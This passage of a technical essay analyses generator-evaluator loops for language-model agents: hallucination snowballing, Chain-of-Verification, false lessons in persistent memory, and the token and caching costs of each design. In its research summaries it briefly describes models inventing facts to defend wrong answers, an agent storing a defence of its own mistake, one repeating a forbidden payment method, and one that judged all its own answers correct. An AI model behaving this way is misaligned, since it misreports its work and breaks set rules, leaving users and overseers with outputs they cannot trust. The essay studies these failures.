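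Variety therefore helps only if the generator has a real chance of finding a right answer and the evaluator can recognise it. Suppose again that each of four independent attempts has a 30% chance of being right, and the loop stops at the first candidate that passes. With a perfect evaluator, the loop ends with a right answer 76% of the time. This falls to 58% if the evaluator passes 90% of right candidates and catches 80% of wrong ones. If it still passes 90% of right candidates but catches only 30% of wrong ones, the loop succeeds 35% of the time, barely better than the 30% for a single attempt, because a wrong candidate usually passes first.

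False rejections also do harm by pushing the generator away from a right answer. In one of Ozer and colleagues' runs, the agent was asked which brewery has its headquarters in Escondido, California. It answered "Stone Brewing Co.", and the evaluator rejected this because the reference answer was "Stone Brewing". By its fifth attempt, the agent was repeatedly searching for breweries in Escondido, and it ran out of steps without answering.

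## Whether separate memory reduces hallucination

A model tends to treat a single false statement in its prompt as a premise and to write more text that agrees with it, much as a rejected candidate in the log can lead the generator to return to an old approach. Separate logs might therefore reduce hallucination by keeping the generator's false statements away from the evaluator, which could then check each fact without having just read an argument for the wrong answer.

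### How one false statement leads to others

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this process in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

They attribute the error to the models answering too early. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began over 95% of their replies with yes or no, before doing any of the work needed to find the answer. After wrongly answering "no" when asked whether a number is prime, the model makes up a factorisation because that is the text that fits best.

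They asked three kinds of questions, 500 of each. Whenever an answer was wrong, they took the false claim from the model's explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| Question | False claims ChatGPT recognised | False claims GPT-4 recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |
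| Do these flights connect the two cities? | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |

The paper gives averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (ChatGPT's is about a point too high, because the paper misstates 98 out of 153 as 68.6%.)

These figures measure hallucination itself, but they overstate the effect of a fresh session alone. The model in the fresh session also got an easier question, since checking one factor takes much less work than testing whether a number is prime. For the primes, the correct answer was always no, so a model inclined to say no would have scored well.

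Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Current reasoning models work this way by default, so they should rarely commit to an answer in the first word. An error in the middle of the reasoning can still lead to more false claims, though. When GPT-4 made errors despite thinking step by step, it identified 55 of its 58 false claims as false in a new session.

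In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes in long, simple tasks when their earlier mistakes were in the prompt. Gemma 3 12B kept going longer when it could read only its most recent turns, and prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to the summary of that research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models are affected too, but letting the model think before it answers removes the effect. These were mistakes in carrying out instructions rather than hallucinations. *MM-Snowball* (2026), which is closer to the question here, describes conversations about images in which models tended to stay consistent with an earlier false statement instead of with the picture.

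### Chain-of-Verification

The closest thing to a controlled test of separate memory and hallucination is from 2023. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used Llama 65B, a model so far behind current ones that the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it varies what the checking step can read. It has four steps, all carried out by the same model without a search engine:

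1. The model drafts an answer. In the paper's example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It reads the draft, the questions and the answers, and writes a final list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

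The versions differ mainly in step 3. In the table, x is the user's request, y the draft, q<sub>i</sub> a question and a<sub>i</sub> its answer. Each prompt also contains a few worked examples.

| Version | What the model reads when it answers question i | When it compares the answers with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | x ‖ y ‖ q<sub>1</sub> ‖ a<sub>1</sub> ‖ … ‖ q<sub>i</sub> | While writing the final answer |
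| Two-step | All the questions and its answers so far, but not y | While writing the final answer |
| Factored | q<sub>i</sub> only | While writing the final answer |
| Factor and revise | q<sub>i</sub> only | In an extra call for each question, before the final answer |

The joint version corresponds to the same-turn arrangement, and the other three hide the draft from the model while it checks the facts. The researchers tested the versions on 56 list questions built from the Wikidata database, 55 harder list questions from Wikipedia categories (such as Mexican animated horror films), 418 factual questions with several short answers, and a set of biographies. For the biographies, another language model looked up each fact and decided whether the sources it found supported that fact.

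| Version | Wikidata lists, precision | Wikipedia lists, precision | Short answers, F1 | Biographies, supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | | |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | | | | 71.4% |

Every version that hid the draft scored better than the joint version. Because the scores measure false statements directly, this is evidence that separation reduces hallucination, though only modestly. Without verification, the model listed an average of 2.95 wrong names per Wikidata question. The joint version cut this to 0.98 and the two-step version to 0.68, so checking the names at all helped much more than hiding the draft. Over 56 questions, the two-step version listed about 17 fewer wrong names than the joint version.

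Verification also removed correct items. On the Wikidata lists, the average number of correct names per question fell from 0.59 to 0.41 in the joint version and to 0.38 in the two-step and factored versions, a loss of about a third in each. On the Wikipedia lists, the versions with separate memory kept more correct names. The average fell from 0.55 to 0.50 in the two-step version and 0.52 in the factored version, but to 0.30 in the joint version, a loss of almost half.

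The biographies became shorter and more accurate. Multiplying the share of supported facts by the average number of facts gives a rough estimate of how many supported facts each version contained.

| Version | Facts per biography | Supported, approx. | Unsupported, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

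By this count, factor and revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and lost only about half a supported fact per biography. It did better than the factored version because it made extra calls to compare each answer with the draft. The best arrangement in this experiment therefore hid the draft while the model recalled the facts and showed it again for the comparison. The extra calls also gave the model more chances to notice a conflict, which may explain part of the gain.

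Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model being more accurate when it recalls one fact than when it writes a long answer. About 17% of the names in the unverified Wikidata lists were right, but when the model was asked a separate question about each name, it answered correctly about 70% of the time.

The wording of the questions also affected precision. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Bloomberg born in New York?" repeats the claim, and in examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to answer yes whether the claim was true or false. The difference is small, but it suggests that the generator's mistake can still reach the evaluator through the question, even after a program clears the evaluator's log.

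### Later versions of the method

No one seems to have repeated the like-for-like comparison of the joint and factored versions on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the factored version as a baseline for maths problems because it keeps the model from repeating its original reasoning. *R-CoV* (2026) adapts the method to questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Accuracy on one benchmark rose by 4.56 points for the older model LLaVA-1.5, but by only 1.78 for Qwen2.5-VL. Both gains are measured against answers without verification, so they don't show what hiding the draft adds.

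*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a training method for models that answer from retrieved documents. A Solver writes the answer. A Proposer breaks it into questions, each paired with the Solver's answer to it. A Checker then answers the questions from the documents alone, without seeing what the Solver wrote. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays all three roles. The reward is 0 if all of the Checker's answers match the Solver's and −1 otherwise.

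Training reduced hallucination. The score on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether a source document supports the whole response, rose from 57% to 85%, and the average over four other tests of consistency with the sources rose from 55% to 75%. But the researchers picked the training checkpoint with the best average on the evaluation benchmarks, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new tests. The reward may also favour answers with fewer checkable claims. The paper's comparisons vary the reward and which roles are trained, but not what the Checker can read, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from hiding the Solver's answer from the Checker.

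*Nomad* (2026) applies the same separation in a working system. An agent explores data for new findings and passes only its final statement to the verifier, with the citations removed. The verifier splits the statement into smaller claims, checks each with its own tools, and reports which ones it could support. A claim that it can't settle within its limit scores 0. According to the paper, few hallucinations should pass, mainly because the verifier looks up the evidence itself. As with other evaluators that use outside evidence, the verifier's tools may matter more than hiding the agent's log from it.

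### False beliefs that survive a fresh session

A new session removes the draft but uses the same weights. In the senator test, GPT-4 wrote that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, which is false. In a new session, it confirmed the claim and added a graduation year, 1917.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model hallucinates when it can't distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, and that most benchmarks then reward it for guessing instead of abstaining. An evaluator has to make the same distinction, so one with the same weights as the generator will probably fail on many of the same facts.

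*VeriHarness* (2026) lists several other advantages an evaluator can have even when it shares the generator's weights. The evaluator can compare several attempts and examine where they disagree. It has a narrower task, it can look up a source for one specific claim, and it can follow checking procedures that people or earlier runs supplied. Most of these advantages require more than giving the evaluator an empty log.

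Comparing attempts won't expose an invention if every attempt invents the same thing. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens across models. One model made up a multiple-choice question about a concept that doesn't exist, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and marked one option as correct. A model then answered the question in a new session, with the options shuffled. The experiment used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families and 8,840 questions in 17 subjects.

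The answering models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Agreement was usually higher when both models came from the same family. In another set of questions, the first model wrote a paragraph about its invented concept before writing the question, and agreement rose to 86% even though the answering models never received the paragraph. Agreement above chance in both sets shows that separate sessions did not make the inventions independent.

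Some of this agreement comes from clues in the wording. In the second set, the marked option was often the longest. When the researchers guessed the answers to 340 questions, they chose the marked option 35% of the time in the first set and 55% in the second. The instructions asked for only a letter, so a choice doesn't prove that a model believed in the concept. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer more than half of the questions in the first set, but only 13% in the second.

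Models were better at noticing that a concept was made up when asked directly whether it was real. This qualifies the advice to use open questions. "Which particles are involved in the Peterson interaction?" presupposes that the interaction exists, so an evaluator should probably check that first. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

Results were more encouraging on a much simpler version of the problem. Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024), in *Good Parenting is all you need*, asked seven models to write a blog post about "the Danish artist Flipfloppidy", who doesn't exist. A reviewing model looked for false information, and the first model could then revise its post. Every pairing of the seven models, including each model with itself, ran 100 times, for 4,900 runs in all. As reviewers, Llama 3 70B recognized that the artist was invented in 98% of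 cases and Mixtral in 55%, while Gemma 7B never did in several pairings.

The study measures hallucination directly, but all 4,900 runs use the same request and the same unlikely name. A reviewer that objected to every artist would have scored 100%, because the study included no posts about real artists. The study also doesn't compare shared with separate logs.

The corrections are also hard to interpret. Llama 3 70B accepted the criticism and revised its post in 86% of cases, but a revised post was not always accurate or about the requested subject. In one example that the paper presents as a success, GPT-4 Turbo kept writing about Flipfloppidy but now called the artist fictional. In another, GPT-4o replaced Flipfloppidy with Asger Jorn, a real Danish painter. An honest answer would have been that the artist doesn't seem to exist.

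### False entries in memory kept across tasks

A false statement in the log of one task disappears when the task ends, unless the program keeps it for later tasks. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines a simple measure of such errors, the memory contamination rate:

ρ = (stored entries that are false) / (all stored entries)

If 8 of an agent's 50 stored lessons are false, its false-lesson rate is 0.16. The next generator may take a false lesson as established fact, and so may the evaluator if both use the same memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that an evaluator's bias can spread to later agents in this way. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that even the best models notice only about 55% of memory entries that are no longer true.

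In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination in the memory itself. They wrote long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, and compared what each memory system stored with what the users had said. Some conversations contain traps. In one, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, but the user's reply mentions Linda and Joseph. The system stores Mark. The table shows results for four systems on the shorter of two sets of conversations. GPT-4o wrote and graded the answers.

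| Memory system | True facts stored | Assistant's false statements ignored | Later answers with false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 45% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 57% | 19% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 52% | 22% |
| Memobase | 15% | 81% | 30% |

In each of these systems, at most 61% of the stored entries were accurate. Memobase ignored the most false statements but also gave the most false answers, probably because it had stored so few true facts that GPT-4o often had nothing to rely on. A strict filter can therefore keep false statements out of memory without reducing hallucination.

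### Lessons that get worse as a model rewrites them

An agent can also damage a good memory by updating it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver has to infer a rule from grids of coloured squares. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. By the tenth pass, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to 53%. (The paper's abstract puts the failure rate at 54%, but the text and figures show that roughly this share succeeded.)

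Accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, so choosing puzzles because the model had solved them doesn't explain the fall here, though such puzzles will often look harder the next time. In a larger repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten passes.

They also gave newer models full control over their own memory for 400 steps.

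| Model | Without memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The paper describes all four models as falling to or below their level without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 stayed eight points above it. Memory helped every model for a while, but later updates erased some or all of the benefit.

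These figures all measure task success, not hallucination. In a plain-language account of the work, Zhang describes the agent as "hallucinating its own past", but many of the bad entries are vague rather than false. For a task that required recolouring the largest object, GPT-5 mini's lesson at first named size as the property to compare. After 50 rewrites, the lesson mentioned only "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so the solver could no longer learn from it what to look for. Other entries lost the conditions under which they applied. One lesson was to use a lighter or an oven to change the state of a substance, which is bad advice if the task is to freeze it.

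Agents that kept the original records of their attempts generally did at least as well as agents that kept rewritten lessons. The original records are long, but they contain no errors introduced by rewriting.

### Evidence-linked memory

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, November 2026) combines short lessons with the original records. Its system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the attempt behind it and to the full trajectory. The agent begins with all the lessons and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

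In one household task, a different memory system had stored the rule that a job is finished once the object sits beside a lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed a task that it could solve without memory. The rule contradicted the trajectory it came from, but the agent had no access to that trajectory.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average score over eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked evidence. About half of the 3.2-point gain over the lessons alone comes from two sets of Minecraft crafting tasks, where scores varied a lot between trials. The version with links also had the extra instructions about when to look up a source, so access to the evidence may not explain the whole gain.

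These results again measure task success, but the study also checked whether false lessons caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three trials without memory. It attributed 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed, and 20% to a wrong lesson. Wrong or misapplied lessons (valid ones used outside their scope) caused 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 when the same lessons were not linked.

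This result complicates the case for separate memory. Hiding the generator's reasoning may help an evaluator judge a new candidate, but anyone checking a stored lesson later needs the record of how it arose.

### Checking lessons before storing them

A program can also screen lessons before they enter memory. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for this called EDV (Execute-Distill-Verify). It targets the "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes a mistake, defends it when reflecting on the attempt, and stores the defence as advice. Suppose an airline forbids customers to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it anyway, gets an error, and concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It then stores a lesson that recommends the forbidden payment again, with the steps rearranged.

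In EDV, two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four trajectories and proposes lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, which enters memory only if both approve it. The models have different roles but share logs, since both voting models read all four trajectories, including their own.

Unlike most work on agent memory, the study measured false entries directly. People labelled lessons from a set of customer-service tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. Of the lessons an agent wrote about its own single attempt, 22% repeated a mistake, versus 11% for a method that compared four attempts by one model and 5% for EDV.

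The vote did much of the filtering. Before it, 80% of the proposed lessons were correct.

| Rule for storing a lesson | Stored lessons that are correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 90.0% | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewer B approves | 91.7% | 88% | 68% |
| Both approve | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

If the two reviewers had made their mistakes independently, they would together have rejected 1 − 0.40 × 0.32, or 87%, of the wrong lessons, which is almost exactly the share they did reject. So these two models seem to have missed fairly different lessons, even though they read the same evidence. But the paper doesn't report how many lessons were labelled, so the match could be luck.

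A further test shows that false lessons cause errors. The researchers took cases in which the agent had retrieved a lesson known to be wrong and ran each case in fresh sessions with the lesson unchanged, removed or corrected, keeping everything else in memory the same.

| Lesson | Mistake repeated | Task solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

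The exact figures are uncertain because each row covers 60 runs on specially selected cases. Without the lesson, the agent still made the mistake in 30% of runs, presumably because the model was already prone to it. Adding a correction therefore helped more than leaving the space empty, much as a specific criticism can help more than a rejection alone.

The effect on ordinary tasks was much smaller. On the customer-service benchmark, adding the vote raised the success rate from 87.1% to 88.6%. With one model in every role, EDV scored between 86.6% and 87.1%, no better than the mixed team without the vote. The reviewers only read the existing trajectories and never tested a lesson, so a mistake would still enter memory if both reviewers believed it.

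## What the loop costs in calls and tokens

Each of EDV's votes takes another model call, and so does each review in a loop. Extra calls mainly slow the loop down, because it has to wait for each reply before it can build the next prompt. Extra tokens cost developers money. A change to the memory can affect the number of calls without affecting the number of tokens, or the reverse, so the two need separate counts.

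### A four-round example

Suppose every call contains P tokens of instructions, including the task. A candidate has a tokens, a piece of feedback has f, and the loop runs for R rounds. Before round t, the log contains (t − 1)(a + f) tokens. With a shared log, the generator reads P + (t − 1)(a + f) tokens in that round, and the evaluator reads the same plus the new candidate. Since 0 + 1 + … + (R − 1) = R(R − 1)/2, the total input is

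shared log: 2PR + aR + (a + f)R(R − 1)

A fresh evaluator reads only P + a tokens each time, which halves the last term:

fresh evaluator: 2PR + aR + (a + f)R(R − 1)/2

If a single call per round both revises the candidate and judges it, the input is

combined call: PR + (a + f)R(R − 1)/2

The last term grows with the square of R because the input to each round includes the text of the earlier rounds. The table uses P = 2,000, a = 1,500, f = 500 and R = 4. Its last column adds 3,000 tokens per round for the generator's reasoning and test output, which stay in the generator's log or the shared log.

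| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens | Input with reasoning and test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 8 | 46,000 | 94,000 |
| Two persistent logs | 8 | 46,000 | 64,000 |
| Fresh evaluator | 8 | 34,000 | 52,000 |
| One combined call per round | 4 | 20,000 | 38,000 |

The candidates and feedback come to 8,000 tokens of output in every row. The extra calls come from splitting the roles, not the log. A separate log saves tokens only if it leaves out something the evaluator would otherwise read. If it keeps all the candidates and feedback, the evaluator reads as much as it would from a shared log that contained nothing else. The figure for combined calls is slightly low, because one prompt has to explain both roles. With 4,000 tokens of instructions, it would be 28,000.

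Doubling the rounds to eight raises the input to 156,000 tokens with a shared log and 100,000 with a fresh evaluator. If the generator also reads only its latest candidate and the feedback on it, eight rounds need 58,000 tokens, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. However, the generator may then return to an older attempt.

### What the simple count leaves out

Checking and revising can use far more tokens than writing the first draft. Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, recorded 30 software tasks in ChatDev, a framework in which LLM agents play the roles in a software company, with GPT-5 in every role. The review stage, in which a reviewer and a programmer take turns, used 59.4% of the tokens on average, and the initial coding used 8.6%. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, visible output 24.4% and hidden reasoning 21.6%. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token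 Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 465 pull requests written by agents, reviewing used about 85% of the tokens for a typical request, partly because the review ran on every request, while the repair stage ran only when the reviewers had comments.

Providers bill a model's hidden reasoning as output. If each call in the example used 3,000 reasoning tokens, eight calls would add 24,000 output tokens, three times the visible output. Four combined calls would add 12,000, unless the model thinks longer when it has two jobs. Developers can't always control or even count these tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens increased measured thinking only from 1,057 to 1,267. The researchers found the provider's own counts unreliable, so they compared systems by the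 budget they requested.

An evaluator with tools usually makes another call for each click or command, and each call includes the previous results as input again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the definitions of its browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to a request, so an evaluator that takes 20 steps in a browser uses 132,000 input tokens on definitions alone. A web search costs another cent, and its results also count as input. Each request for evidence missing from the evaluator's prompt adds another call.

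False alarms add whole rounds, and later rounds use more tokens. In the example, a fifth round would add 21,500 input tokens with a shared log, almost half as many as the first four rounds combined, and 13,500 with a fresh evaluator.

These additions explain how measured costs can rise so steeply. Anthropic's application builder, for example, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. In the Omni-MATH study, Yang and colleagues counted an average of 48,123 tokens per problem for the single agent, 400,351 for the pipeline and 616,499 for the broadcast design. But the pipeline sent more answers to the outside checker, 2.19 per problem compared with 1.35 for the broadcast design. If one outside check cost more than the price of about 257,000 tokens, as a laboratory test or an expert's time easily could, the broadcast design would be cheaper than the pipeline.

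### Prompt caching

Much of the repeated input costs far less than the table suggests. When two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store the processed form of that text and charge less to read it again. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for at least 30 minutes on its recent models, and 0.05 times the normal price to read it back on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Anthropic charges the same multiples for Claude Opus 5.5, but its standard cache lasts only five minutes, so it could expire while an evaluator spends ten minutes running tests. Output costs five times as much as input on Opus 5.5.

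The match has to be exact from the first token, so a shared log gets no benefit from sharing if its prompts open with "You are the generator" in one call and "You are the evaluator" in the next. The developer has to put the instructions for both roles at the start and name the current role at the end. This makes the prompts longer, but each candidate is then cached once for both roles. The table gives all charges in equivalent ordinary input tokens at Opus 5.5 rates. It assumes that every log is cached, that the fresh evaluator's instructions are cached but its candidates are not, and that both roles use the same model.

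| Arrangement | Input without caching | Input with caching | With caching, plus output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 46,000 | 16,900 | 56,900 |
| Two persistent logs | 46,000 | 23,300 | 63,300 |
| Fresh evaluator | 34,000 | 19,400 | 59,400 |
| One combined call per round | 20,000 | 10,600 | 50,600 |

With caching, the shared log becomes slightly cheaper than the fresh evaluator. Once output is included, the most expensive arrangement costs only about 25% more than the cheapest, so with short candidates and few rounds, we wouldn't choose a memory arrangement to save money. Caching helps less if the evaluator is a different model, because it can't reuse the generator's cache. It also helps less if a summary replaces old rounds, because this changes the start of the prompt and the provider must reprocess everything after the change.

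### The same budget spent on independent attempts

A loop should also beat other uses of the same money. The simplest is to make several independent attempts and keep the most common answer, or the first one that passes a test. In the example, an independent attempt reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,500. Four rounds of the loop write as many tokens as five attempts. At Opus 5.5's prices, four rounds on a shared log cost as much as nine attempts without caching, because the loop reads much more, and as much as seven with caching. Independent attempts can also run at the same time, and they suit Anthropic's half-price batch service for jobs that can wait. A loop would have to wait for a new batch at every step.

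*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with generating an equal number independently. The models wrote programs, ran the task's tests, explained any failure and attempted a repair. On the APPS benchmark, GPT-4's success rate with ten first drafts and one repair each was 1.05 times its rate with an equal number of independent programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs each, the ratio was 0.97. The quality of the explanation mattered more. When human programmers explained the failures, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 explained them.

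*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) studies loops that have no tests or other outside evidence. Mirzaei ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks, counted the tokens each method wrote, and compared its accuracy with that of a vote among independent answers using the same number of tokens. The table shows the results for the largest model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

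| Method | Tokens written | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflexion, three forced retries | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| The model picks the best of eight answers | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

Self-Refine produced almost five times as much text as a single attempt, with no improvement. Across all models and both benchmarks, no method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Counting input as well would make the loops look worse, since they take in their earlier text again as input.

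The retries in the table are forced because Reflexion normally retries only if the model judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so without forced retries the loop always stopped after one attempt. A developer who looked only at the low call and token counts and decent accuracy might have thought the reflection was working.

These are small models of an older generation, and the result doesn't carry over directly to current ones. Letting the model pick among eight answers, rather than taking the most common one, lowered the score by as much as 17 points at 3 billion parameters, but by only one to two points at 7 billion.

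In a wider audit, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found a similar pattern across nine studies of systems with several communicating agents, many of them debates rather than generator-evaluator loops. The systems beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they were no longer ahead when compared with a vote among independent answers. Against votes or matched budgets, the systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical audits, so the average isn't a measure of how such systems perform in general.

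Differences in the baseline explain some apparent contradictions between papers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that a debating group beat one agent with a long chain of reasoning at the same number of generated tokens, and that a plain vote did at least as well as the debate. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* found that the single agent did better. In one of its tests, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent scored 55% and a sequence of model calls scored 51%. With 100 thinking tokens, the single agent scored 33% and the sequence 46%, but the sequence also wrote nearly four times as much visible text, which the budget didn't cover.

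Loops do better when tests provide the feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models repair short Python programs after reading the error messages. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts, and solved at least as many problems for every model except the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters. The error messages came from the same tests that decided the score, and a developer with incomplete tests wouldn't have that feedback. Each prompt contained only the latest program and its error, so the total input didn't grow with the square of the number of rounds. Most of the benefit came early. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86.6% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, 95.7% after one repair and 96.3% after four.

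How many earlier attempts the model reads before each new one may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), independent attempts at programming problems consistently beat attempts made one after another. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, extra attempts didn't help when the model read all the earlier ones, but did when it read only the latest.

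A system that makes several independent attempts needs a good way to choose among them. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) compared a loop that used evidence from the database to correct queries with three independent queries at the same budget, where the program kept the first query that returned any result. GPT-4o scored 0.542 with the loop, 0.527 with a single attempt and 0.467 with the three queries. A wrong query can easily return something, so the extra attempts mostly gave the program more chances to accept a wrong one.

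### What persistent memory costs

In the calculations so far, the log lasts for one task. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of keeping reasoning from one question to the next. In their system, several agents, including a critic, divide up a question and pass each other short summaries. The system also stores its reasoning on every question and can add similar earlier reasoning to a later prompt. The researchers ran the system with and without this recall on eight sets of about 100 questions, and cleared the store before each run. The main model was Qwen3.5-35B.

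Dividing the work reduced the peak size of the KV cache, the memory where a server holds a call's processed tokens, from 35.5 to 14.3 MiB. These peaks correspond to about 3,600 and 1,460 tokens in the largest call. Total traffic was about 1.6 times as high because there were more calls. The memory saving matters to people who run models on their own small devices, but a customer who pays by the token would probably see a larger bill.

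Recall raised the peak by 0.368 MiB, or about 38 tokens, with a 95% interval from 0.167 to 0.590. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.1 to +4.6, so the study detected no benefit. It had little chance of detecting one, because each question came with its own evidence and had little to do with the others. In the six sets the researchers checked, the store had anything similar enough to retrieve for only 24% of questions. Son and colleagues conclude that their test doesn't settle whether memory is useful. The test also doesn't compare shared with separate logs, since both versions passed messages between the agents in the same way.

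Their account of earlier mistakes is useful to anyone planning such a test. In one comparison, an apparent 37-point gain from memory came from a repair to the code that read the model's multiple-choice answers, which only the version with memory had received. With the same code in both versions, the gain was one point. The detailed records also contain a false alarm of the kind that adds rounds. The system correctly answered that the studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* was founded in 1985, but the critic scored the answer 0 out of 1 and called it "factually incorrect". The system still returned the right answer.

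Memory systems often add tokens that agents don't use. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems with three memory systems. Most of the entries that reached the agent were irrelevant, and it ignored 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Success rates stayed within 0.4 points of those without memory. Memory can still save money compared with sending the entire history every time. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that, with caching taken into account, a store of extracted facts became cheaper after about ten questions on the same history. However, GPT-5-mini was significantly more accurate with the full history on two of three benchmarks.

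### When an evaluator pays for itself

An evaluator is worth having if the errors it removes would have cost more than the reviews, the revisions and the damage from false alarms. Take a loop with one review and at most one revision. As before, p is the share of candidates that are right before the review, and c is the share of wrong ones the evaluator catches. Let s be the share of caught errors that the revision repairs, q the share of right candidates that the evaluator wrongly rejects, and b the share of those that the revision then breaks. If L is the cost of delivering a wrong result, K the price of a review and V the price of a revision, the net value per candidate is

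L × [(1 − p)cs − pqb] − K − V × [(1 − p)c + pq]

At Opus 5.5's prices, a review by the fresh evaluator in the example costs 2.4 cents and a revision costs 4.6 cents. In the table, a revision is assumed to repair half of the caught errors and break a fifth of the wrongly rejected candidates.

| Right before review | Errors caught | False alarms | Repaired per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 | The evaluator pays if an error costs more than |
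|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 10% | 45 | 14 | $1.01 |
| 95% | 30% | 10% | 7.5 | 19 | never |
| 95% | 80% | 10% | 20 | 19 | $30 |
| 95% | 30% | 2% | 7.5 | 3.8 | $6.91 |

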